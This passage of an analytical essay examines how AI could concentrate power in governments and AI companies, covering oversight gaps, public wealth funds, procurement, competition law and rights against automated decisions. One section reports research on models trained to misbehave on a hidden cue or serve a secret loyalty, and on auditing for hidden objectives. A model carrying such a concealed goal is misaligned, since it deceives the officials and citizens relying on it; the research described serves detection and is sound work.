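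Oversight is hardest in national security. Rozenshtein uses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" to describe an AI system that nobody can fully explain and that secrecy rules hide from outsiders. A congressional committee may be unable to get the system's records, or to understand them if it does. Automated action can also be too fast for courts. O'Keefe and colleagues note that judges can normally stop an unlawful programme while a case is pending, but if the government completes the programme within hours, the people it harmed can only seek compensation afterwards.

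Government secrets would also be less likely to leak. The My Lai massacre, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed all became public because someone inside the government spoke up. Agencies will build their AI systems to protect secrets, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect officials to be tempted to use those systems for their most controversial work.

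Rozenshtein's most far-reaching prediction is that AI could act as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, applying the president's preferences to routine decisions throughout the government. The democratic case for this is that voters elect the president and not the civil servants who may frustrate the president's policies. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that a more effective executive has benefits. But voters can judge a president only at elections, and a president who controls every office can influence what they know when they vote.

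### A company the state cannot do without

A company could gain power over a state without planning to. If the army, the tax office and the welfare ministry all relied on one company's models and could not switch, its executives could ask for favourable laws, knowing that ministers could not risk a dispute with the company. This would be an extreme form of capture, but the company would still be bargaining with an elected government.

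Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two ways power could become more concentrated. The first is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, explain how this could happen through internal deployment, in which a company uses an AI system without making it available to outsiders. A company always has its most advanced models before anyone else does. If these models can do the work of its AI researchers, they help build better models, which do the research even faster. The leading company then pulls further ahead, and may release less to avoid helping competitors.

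Governments and rivals could therefore be slow to learn how powerful a company had become. For example, the US government learned of the weaknesses in internet cryptography because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to report them.

The second way is secret loyalty, where a developer trains a model to secretly serve someone's interests, and the loyalty remains after the state starts using the model. Experiments suggest this is technically possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained language models to behave badly only when given a particular cue. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

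Inspectors can sometimes detect a model's hidden objective, however. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue one. Three teams identified the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. A government that uses a model only through the supplier's website would have similarly limited access.

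A company has no police, courts or army of its own, so a government can arrest its executives and seize its data centres. This check on the company's power lasts as long as the people who would carry out the arrests don't depend on the company's systems. It would be weakest in a state that had replaced many of its soldiers and investigators with AI models from a single supplier.

### States that no longer need their citizens

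Citizens could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence governments and economies explicitly, by voting, protesting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because governments and companies need their work. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because no modern state has had to manage without its citizens' work.

A government that relies on taxing people's incomes has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and employed. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of the US federal government's revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from the profits of AI companies, and the government would raise more by supporting data centres than by supporting schools. The need for soldiers gives states a similar reason to treat citizens well.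 Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service.

People who fear that AI will make governments depend less on their citizens point to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

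Retired people are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Economic usefulness is therefore not the only source of political influence. But retired people live in countries that still need their children's work, and a government that took away their votes would anger the workers and soldiers it relies on. If a government didn't need anyone's work or military service, nobody would have that protection.

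Other institutions might not correct the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, this would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would also give the state economic power over citizens, because they would depend on the state instead of financing it. The same objection applies to a public wealth fund that pays dividends, unless people have a right to the money that no government can easily take away. Companies that profit from replacing workers would also have more money to lobby and advertise in favour of replacing more of them.

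Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people might be richer and safer than today, and still vote, but AI systems would advise politicians on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the absolute form, people could struggle to get food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power as a systemic risk, which comes from how AI fits into society and can arise without anyone intending it.

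This is a chain of predictions, and the later steps are much less certain than the early ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that handing over decisions does not in itself disempower people, who may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. On its account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. A city that lets software set its bus timetable can go back to planners the next year, but a country that handed tax inspection to software would find it much harder to reverse course if it had dismissed its inspectors, closed the courses that trained them and lost the records they worked from.

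### Fewer objectors and fewer people who notice

Close ties between government and AI companies make abuses of power more likely by reducing the number of independent bodies that might object. Suppose there are five such bodies: the company that supplies the AI system, a rival company, a regulator, a parliamentary committee and a court. If each has an independent 30% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one does is 83%. Now suppose both companies stay silent because of government contracts and shareholdings, and the regulator's staff stay silent because they hope for jobs in the industry. Only the committee and the court are left, and the chance falls to 51%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a country can lose much of its protection without abolishing any institution.

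The effect of government share ownership depends on who is abusing power. A government that owns shares in an AI company might learn sooner that the company's executives were building up dangerous capabilities, but it would lose money by exposing them. If the government were abusing power, it would be awkward for the company to denounce its own shareholder.

A complete merger would leave the fewest people to object. Some American strategists want a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that such a system would let its owner defeat any foreign army. They argue that it would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. The race would make this worse,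 because the project would have to be fast and secret. Their conclusion depends on the military assumption, which they do not defend. Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns about secret use of AI inside companies would remain if those companies merged with government projects.

Reliance on AI for judgement creates a different weakness, because citizens must notice an abuse before they can oppose it. A leaked document achieves little if few people hear about it or believe it. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027, after which the government floods the internet with messages tailored to each reader. A parent in Ohio reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while a law student next door reads about partisan witch hunts. He argues that the First Amendment would not prevent this, because courts have held that it does not restrict the government's own speech.

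The evidence on persuasion makes parts of this scenario doubtful. In the British experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, and people had to talk to the chatbot instead of just reading a message. Opponents could also use AI to spread their own messages. A less visible danger may be more realistic. If most people asked one or two chatbots whether a scandal mattered, a government with influence over the companies behind them could ask for cautious answers that described the evidence as disputed, and few users would notice.

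AI could also help people notice abuses. A chatbot can explain a 900-page budget bill to someone who would never have read it, and a journalist can use one to search thousands of contracts. Reliance on AI could make citizens more or less alert, depending partly on whether they can compare answers from sources that do not share an owner or backer.

### How experts rank the risk

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks put the concentration of power near the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their minds. The study recruited 272 AI specialists from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

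The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual, and once assuming governments and organisations take sensible, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the four risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

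| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The last column is more informative than the ranking, because the gap between first and fourth place is too small to mean anything. Experts thought that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance from concentration of power by only about two-fifths. One expert called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to benefit from it. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them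 most, 23.5% included concentration of power. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

These numbers are not estimates of the chance of a coup, because Saeri and colleagues defined the risk more broadly, as a concentration of power *and resources* that leads to unfair distribution and greater inequality. An expert who feared only that a few companies would become enormously rich could have given it a high score. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or the collapse of democracy around the world, but it could also mean a far less serious financial loss of more than $100 billion.

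The 18% estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts were not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk take the concentration of power as seriously as weapons, but weak evidence about how likely that concentration is.

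### Reasons to doubt the danger

Competition is the most obvious protection against a dominant company. Several developers sell advanced models, and a government that can switch between them is hard for any one company to coerce. But competition gives less protection against a government. A leader who wants an obedient AI system needs only one willing supplier, and having more suppliers makes it easier to find one. The Pentagon found one after Anthropic refused its terms. Competition could also weaken if AI that does AI research lets the leading developer get far ahead of the others.

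Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to help against both dangers, because neither a company nor a ministry can withdraw them. Opposition parties, newspapers and small countries could use them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping advanced AI available to many groups, and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

A newspaper that downloads a model still lacks the government's power, because it has no police force or tax records and usually has only a tiny fraction of the government's computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues call AI, as companies now develop it, "a centralizing technology", because a few owners can control data centres and models more easily than anyone could control millions of skilled workers. Criminals and would-be dictators can also use models that nobody can withdraw, but restricting models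 to prevent this gives more control to whoever imposes the restrictions.

Federal systems and courts are a stronger obstacle. In the United States, the states run their own police forces and elections, and a president can't dismiss a governor. Judges have ruled against the administration on important matters, including part of its case against Anthropic. Someone who wanted to take over the country would have to overcome many separate authorities with their own staff. Countries such as Britain and France, where the central government controls more, have fewer of these authorities. Judges also rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and if AI systems did the officials' work, a court order would take effect only if someone had built the systems to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues list this among the questions researchers should study.

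Governments may adopt technology too slowly for any of this to happen soon. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch, and that government will probably continue to lag behind business. But adoption is growing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI as of April 13, 2026, with 1,818 of them in operation or on trial. This count reveals little about power, because it gives a tool that transcribes meetings the same weight as one that picks people for investigation. The average speed of adoption may also be the wrong measure, because a leader who wanted to escape checks on their power would need obedient systems in the army, the police and the intelligence services, but not in every department.

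Some people think the real danger is the reverse, a weak state facing strong companies. On this view, a government without its own experts can't inspect AI models, tax the profits from them or replace a supplier that misbehaves, and worrying about presidents distracts from companies that nobody elected. The experts in the Delphi study would agree with part of this, since they rated governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that can't keep up with AI, as another severe risk. They gave most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to developers, governments and other rule-makers. Saeri and colleagues warn that safeguards on both sides could weaken together, because competition tempts companies to cut corners and to press governments for looser rules.

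This is a good argument for a more capable state, but a state can be capable without having an unchecked leader. A tax office with thousands of skilled inspectors and excellent software can still lose in court to a citizen it has overcharged. A government can also be both weak towards companies and dangerous to citizens, for example if it cannot audit the model its police use but can arrest the people the model picks out. Hiring more experts would help the government judge the supplier, but it would protect those people only if some of the experts were free to object and someone outside the government had the power to act on their objections.

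## Rules and ownership arrangements proposed to limit that power

Many proposals for limiting the combined power of governments and AI companies would weaken one tie between them and strengthen another. Public ownership is the clearest example, because shares give a government both influence over a company and a reason to want it to prosper. Other proposals concern how governments buy AI, how companies compete and spend money on politics, and what citizens can demand after a machine decides their case. Some of these are already law, but the laws have large gaps.

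### The Sanders fund and its critics

Senator Sanders introduced his bill on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, which Fortune (2026) describes as those with more than $200 million in annual sales. A public wealth fund would hold the shares. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), a seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Large companies that also run other businesses would have to split off their AI business.

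Sanders's bill is meant to end private owners' sole control of AI. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) gives his three reasons for it: AI companies owe the public something because they trained their models on material that everyone else wrote, voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and the gains could pay for dividends or public services. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* emphasizes the plan's board seats, which would let the fund block decisions that harm Americans.

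Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says paying out 5% a year would give everyone more than $1,000. That would cost $350 billion a year. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, Thierer points out that the leading AI developers are not yet profitable. If they paid no dividends, the fund could raise the money only by borrowing or selling shares, and each sale would reduce its voting power.

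Thierer objects mainly to the control that shares would give politicians. He notes in his essay for the R Street Institute that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The public can see whether a steel plant stays open, but might never find out if officials pressed an AI company to change how its chatbot discusses the president.

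Other critics share Bloomberg's worry that a government with shares would protect the companies. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, on Schneier on Security, expect a fund that owned part of Nvidia to support the company's chip sales as eagerly as any private investor would. Some evidence of this already exists in other industries. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* describes three US departments buying stakes in companies while promising to use state power to make those stakes more valuable.

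The two sides also disagree about who would lose money if AI shares crashed. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, while *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that public ownership would "socialize the downside". The fund would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no purchase price to lose. But a government that had promised every voter $1,000 a year would find it very hard to let the companies fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

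### Votes, dividends and distance from ministers

A public fund that held only non-voting shares would give ministers much less control over AI companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already has publicly traded shares that carry no vote but receive the same dividend per share as its other shares. However, the public would not get the voice in the companies that Sanders wants, and the government would have just as much reason to protect them, since it would make the same money from them.

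Another approach is to let the fund keep its votes but limit politicians' control over them. Monk, whose paper on a US fund is described in Top1000funds' *US sovereign wealth fund could be a game-changer*, recommends an arm's-length or even "double arm's-length" structure so that the fund can make independent commercial decisions. Norway's oil fund is the best-known model. Parliament sets the framework, the finance ministry writes the investment mandate, and the central bank, Norges Bank, chooses and votes the shares. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares.

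Spreading investments widely also weakens the motive to protect any one industry. Norway's fund was worth $2.1 trillion in November 2025, and the technology shares most at issue that month made up as much as $230 billion of that. If a new safety rule cut the value of those shares by 10%, the fund would lose about 1% of its value, while a fund that held only AI shares would lose 10%.

Even that weaker motive affected Norway's politicians. An independent ethics council used to recommend which companies the fund should exclude, and the central bank made the final decision. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the company's bulldozers were being used in Gaza. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that this would set a "template" for selling the fund's most profitable shares, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics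 Pause* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet also did work for the Israeli government (The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules*, 2025). Parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the ethics rules (European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*).

Norwegian politicians had set up a system to limit their own power over the fund, but they lifted those limits within months of the system threatening a large part of it. They did so by a public vote and appointed a committee to write better rules. NHH Bulletin's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the committee recommended giving the central bank more responsibility for following up companies. An arm's-length fund makes it harder for a minister to phone a company and demand a favour, but the state still has an interest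 in the company's share price.

OpenAI's executives have suggested a fund like Alaska's (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*, 2026). Alaska invests its oil revenue broadly instead of keeping it in the companies that drill there. A fund that copied Alaska would gradually sell its AI shares to buy other investments, and so lose its influence over AI companies. The table compares the main designs.

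| Design | Influence over AI companies through the shares | Government's reason to protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Half the stock, with votes | Very strong | Very strong |
| Half the stock, without votes | Weak | Very strong |
| A small stake with a golden share | A veto over certain decisions | Moderate |
| Small stakes in a diversified fund | Some, mostly through the managers' votes | Weaker, though it was enough to matter in Norway |
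| Taxes and no shares | None | Some, since tax revenue rises with the industry |

Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer the last option, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use. They also want public institutions to build and run an AI model that private products would have to match, as a way to influence how companies behave. Swiss researchers have built such a model, Apertus, and are open about its training data, but it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models. A more capable public model would carry its own risk, because citizens would be consulting a system that their government had trained.

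The US government has no sovereign wealth fund. President Trump signed an order in February 2025 that Omarova (2026), in *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs*, describes as mandating one. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, finds that the administration has made little progress since. Instead, separate agencies have struck 30 investment deals worth $27 billion. The income goes to the government, with no specific use defined in advance. This arrangement is close to direct control, with no arm's-length manager and no dividend for citizens. Some Americans may benefit from AI shares sooner through public pension plans that have invested in Anthropic (Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*).

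### Buying from several suppliers

Procurement rules could make a public office less dependent on a supplier without changing who owns the supplier. The office would keep its records in a format that other products can read, and would own the definitions, instructions and test cases that its staff develop. It would also run some of its real work on a second company's system, to check that the system works before a replacement is needed.

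In April 2025 the White House budget office told American civilian agencies to guard against lock-in when buying AI, including through contract terms on moving data and models. The instructions don't cover national security systems, where secrecy and clearances leave agencies with the fewest alternatives. In the European Union, the Data Act has required cloud providers since September 2025 to help customers switch, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for switching. But a provider can keep its trade secrets, so a hospital might get its records back without the software that linked them together.

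Using several suppliers costs more and gives more outsiders access to sensitive records. It also shifts power towards the government, because a defence ministry that could replace any AI company within a week would have little to fear from its suppliers and could threaten them more easily. Systems that can be moved between suppliers therefore need rules that protect companies from what happened to Anthropic. For example, a government could be allowed to stop buying from a company but not to punish the company's other customers.

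### Competition law

Competition authorities can stop one company from becoming the only supplier, and they have started to consider AI. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search, barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company. Merger law applies to changes of control, but a developer can also come to depend on a larger company by renting its data centres.

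Sanders's bill would go further by splitting companies' AI businesses from their other businesses. With more independent companies, there would be more that could object to an abuse of power, but they might also race each other harder. The experts in the Delphi study considered competition between developers about as dangerous as the concentration of power. Antitrust enforcement can also be used to coerce companies, because a president who influences which mergers go through can ask for favours in return. Courts therefore need to be able to review the reasons for each decision.

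### Political money, job moves and disclosure

Federal law already forbids companies with government contracts from giving money to federal candidates, parties or super PACs. The ban doesn't stop their executives from giving their own money, as Brockman and Amodei did. Congress can't easily limit those donations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the government may not limit independent political spending by companies, and an appeals court then struck down limits on what people can give to groups that only spend independently. In 2024 voters in Maine approved a $5,000 cap on donations to such groups, but a federal judge blocked it the next year.

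Many other democracies limit campaign spending or ban corporate donations. Such limits would make legislators less afraid of hostile advertising, but the politicians who write the rules may favour their own parties. Broad limits could also silence a company that wanted to criticise the government. A narrower rule could require advertisements to name their largest donors and those donors' industries, so that voters would know when an AI company had funded an advertisement that never mentions AI.

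The law on moving between AI companies and government is strict but has many exceptions. American officials commit a crime if they work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, unless the government grants a waiver, as it did for David Sacks. Congress could limit waivers or require officials to sell their shares first. Stricter rules would discourage some of the people who know enough to inspect advanced models from taking government jobs, unless the government also paid more for their skills.

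Disclosure is easier to agree on but less powerful. Since 2024 the British government has required its central departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The EU's AI Act will make public authorities register high-risk systems in a database, but only regulators will be able to see the entries for policing and migration. Detailed entries may help fraudsters avoid detection, but citizens learn very little from an entry that only names the product. They would learn much more about who decides from error rates, the share of recommendations that staff reject and the share of appeals that succeed.

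### AI that obeys the law

Officials can refuse unlawful orders, and another proposal would preserve that check after AI has taken over their work. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in a 2025 paper that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the person in charge tells them to. They think this matters most when the agents do government work. If a president ordered such an agent to delete records that a court had demanded, it would refuse, as a conscientious clerk would.

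The "all lawful uses" clause that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic would have left it mostly to the government's own lawyers to decide which uses were lawful. An AI system designed to follow the law would itself refuse clearly illegal orders.

No country generally requires such systems. Governments could demand them through procurement, since they already write conditions about AI behaviour into contracts. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A president could use the same power to demand obedience instead.

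The hardest problem is deciding who interprets the law. Judges often disagree, as they did about Anthropic, and an AI system that refused every order of doubtful legality could paralyse an elected government. Refusing only clearly illegal orders would be easier to justify, but many abuses of power begin with orders whose legality is unclear. Because the developer would train the system to interpret the law, outside inspectors would need to test it with lawful and unlawful orders and check that it treated presidents of either party the same way. Even a system that followed the law perfectly would carry out cruel laws that some human officials would refuse to enforce.

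### Rights to an explanation and a human decision

European law already gives people some protection from decisions by machine. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

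The word "solely" looks like an easy way out, since an organisation could simply add an employee who clicks "approve". Two courts have made that harder:

- In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision and that it only supplied a number. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.
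- In April 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement Uber described was not much more than symbolic.

If a public office buys risk scores and its officials nearly always follow them, the SCHUFA ruling may mean that the company calculating the scores is making the decisions in law as well as in practice. Claimants still have to find out how much the officials relied on the score, and the office may be the only one that knows.

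A third ruling, from February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If the credit company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which then decides what she may see.

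This right is strong as written, and it would have helped in a case like Robodebt by exposing the averaging. It is harder to satisfy with a large language model, because its developers often can't say why it gave a particular answer. It is safest for a public office not to let such a model make decisions that the office must explain.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many used for welfare benefits, policing, asylum and courts. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject their output and stop them. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems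 must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, policing and migration | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
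| Older systems that public authorities already use | August 2, 2030 |

Companies had argued that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The delay gives public authorities more time to prepare, but also more time to install systems that will not have to comply until 2030.

### Does human review catch errors?

These laws assume that a person who checks a machine's answer will notice when it is wrong. In a 2022 study, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the evidence doesn't support this assumption. He warned that oversight rules can make things worse by giving officials a reason to adopt flawed systems and someone to blame when those systems fail.

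Experts can miss errors too. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 46%.

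Human review can also introduce new errors. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to do harm when the AI was better. Requiring a human to approve every decision could therefore lower accuracy when the system is very good. The requirement might still be worth having, because someone remains responsible and can respond to facts the system did not take into account.

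Appeals seem to work better than routine approval of recommendations. In recent years British tribunals have found for the claimant in around two-thirds of the disability benefit appeals they heard. Human officials made the original decisions, and the figure doesn't show how often they were wrong overall, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But unlike an employee clicking through recommendations, a tribunal hears from the claimant, often sees new evidence and doesn't work for the office that made the decision.

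Governments could test whether routine human review of automated decisions catches errors. Airports test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of bags and recording how many the screeners notice. A welfare office could similarly add invented cases with known errors to its officials' work. If the officials missed most of the errors, the office would know that their review was not an effective safeguard.

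### The British call for human control

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact". Its four aims, as set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), are:

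- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

So far the call is not binding. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them voluntary evaluations by the AI Security Institute. The institute is to publish proposed international standards, but only "for discussion". Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). G20 agreements are political promises, so even a signed compact would bind companies only in countries that turned it into law.

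American support looks unlikely. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News. The other members could go ahead without the United States, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025, when they adopted a declaration despite an American boycott. But most of the leading developers are American, and the new rules would apply to them only where they did business abroad.

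The principle that humans should keep control also leaves open which humans. Burnham said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, but a president who personally commanded an obedient AI army would also satisfy the principle. Independent checks would come closer to limiting that kind of power, provided they cover governments' own systems as well as the companies'.
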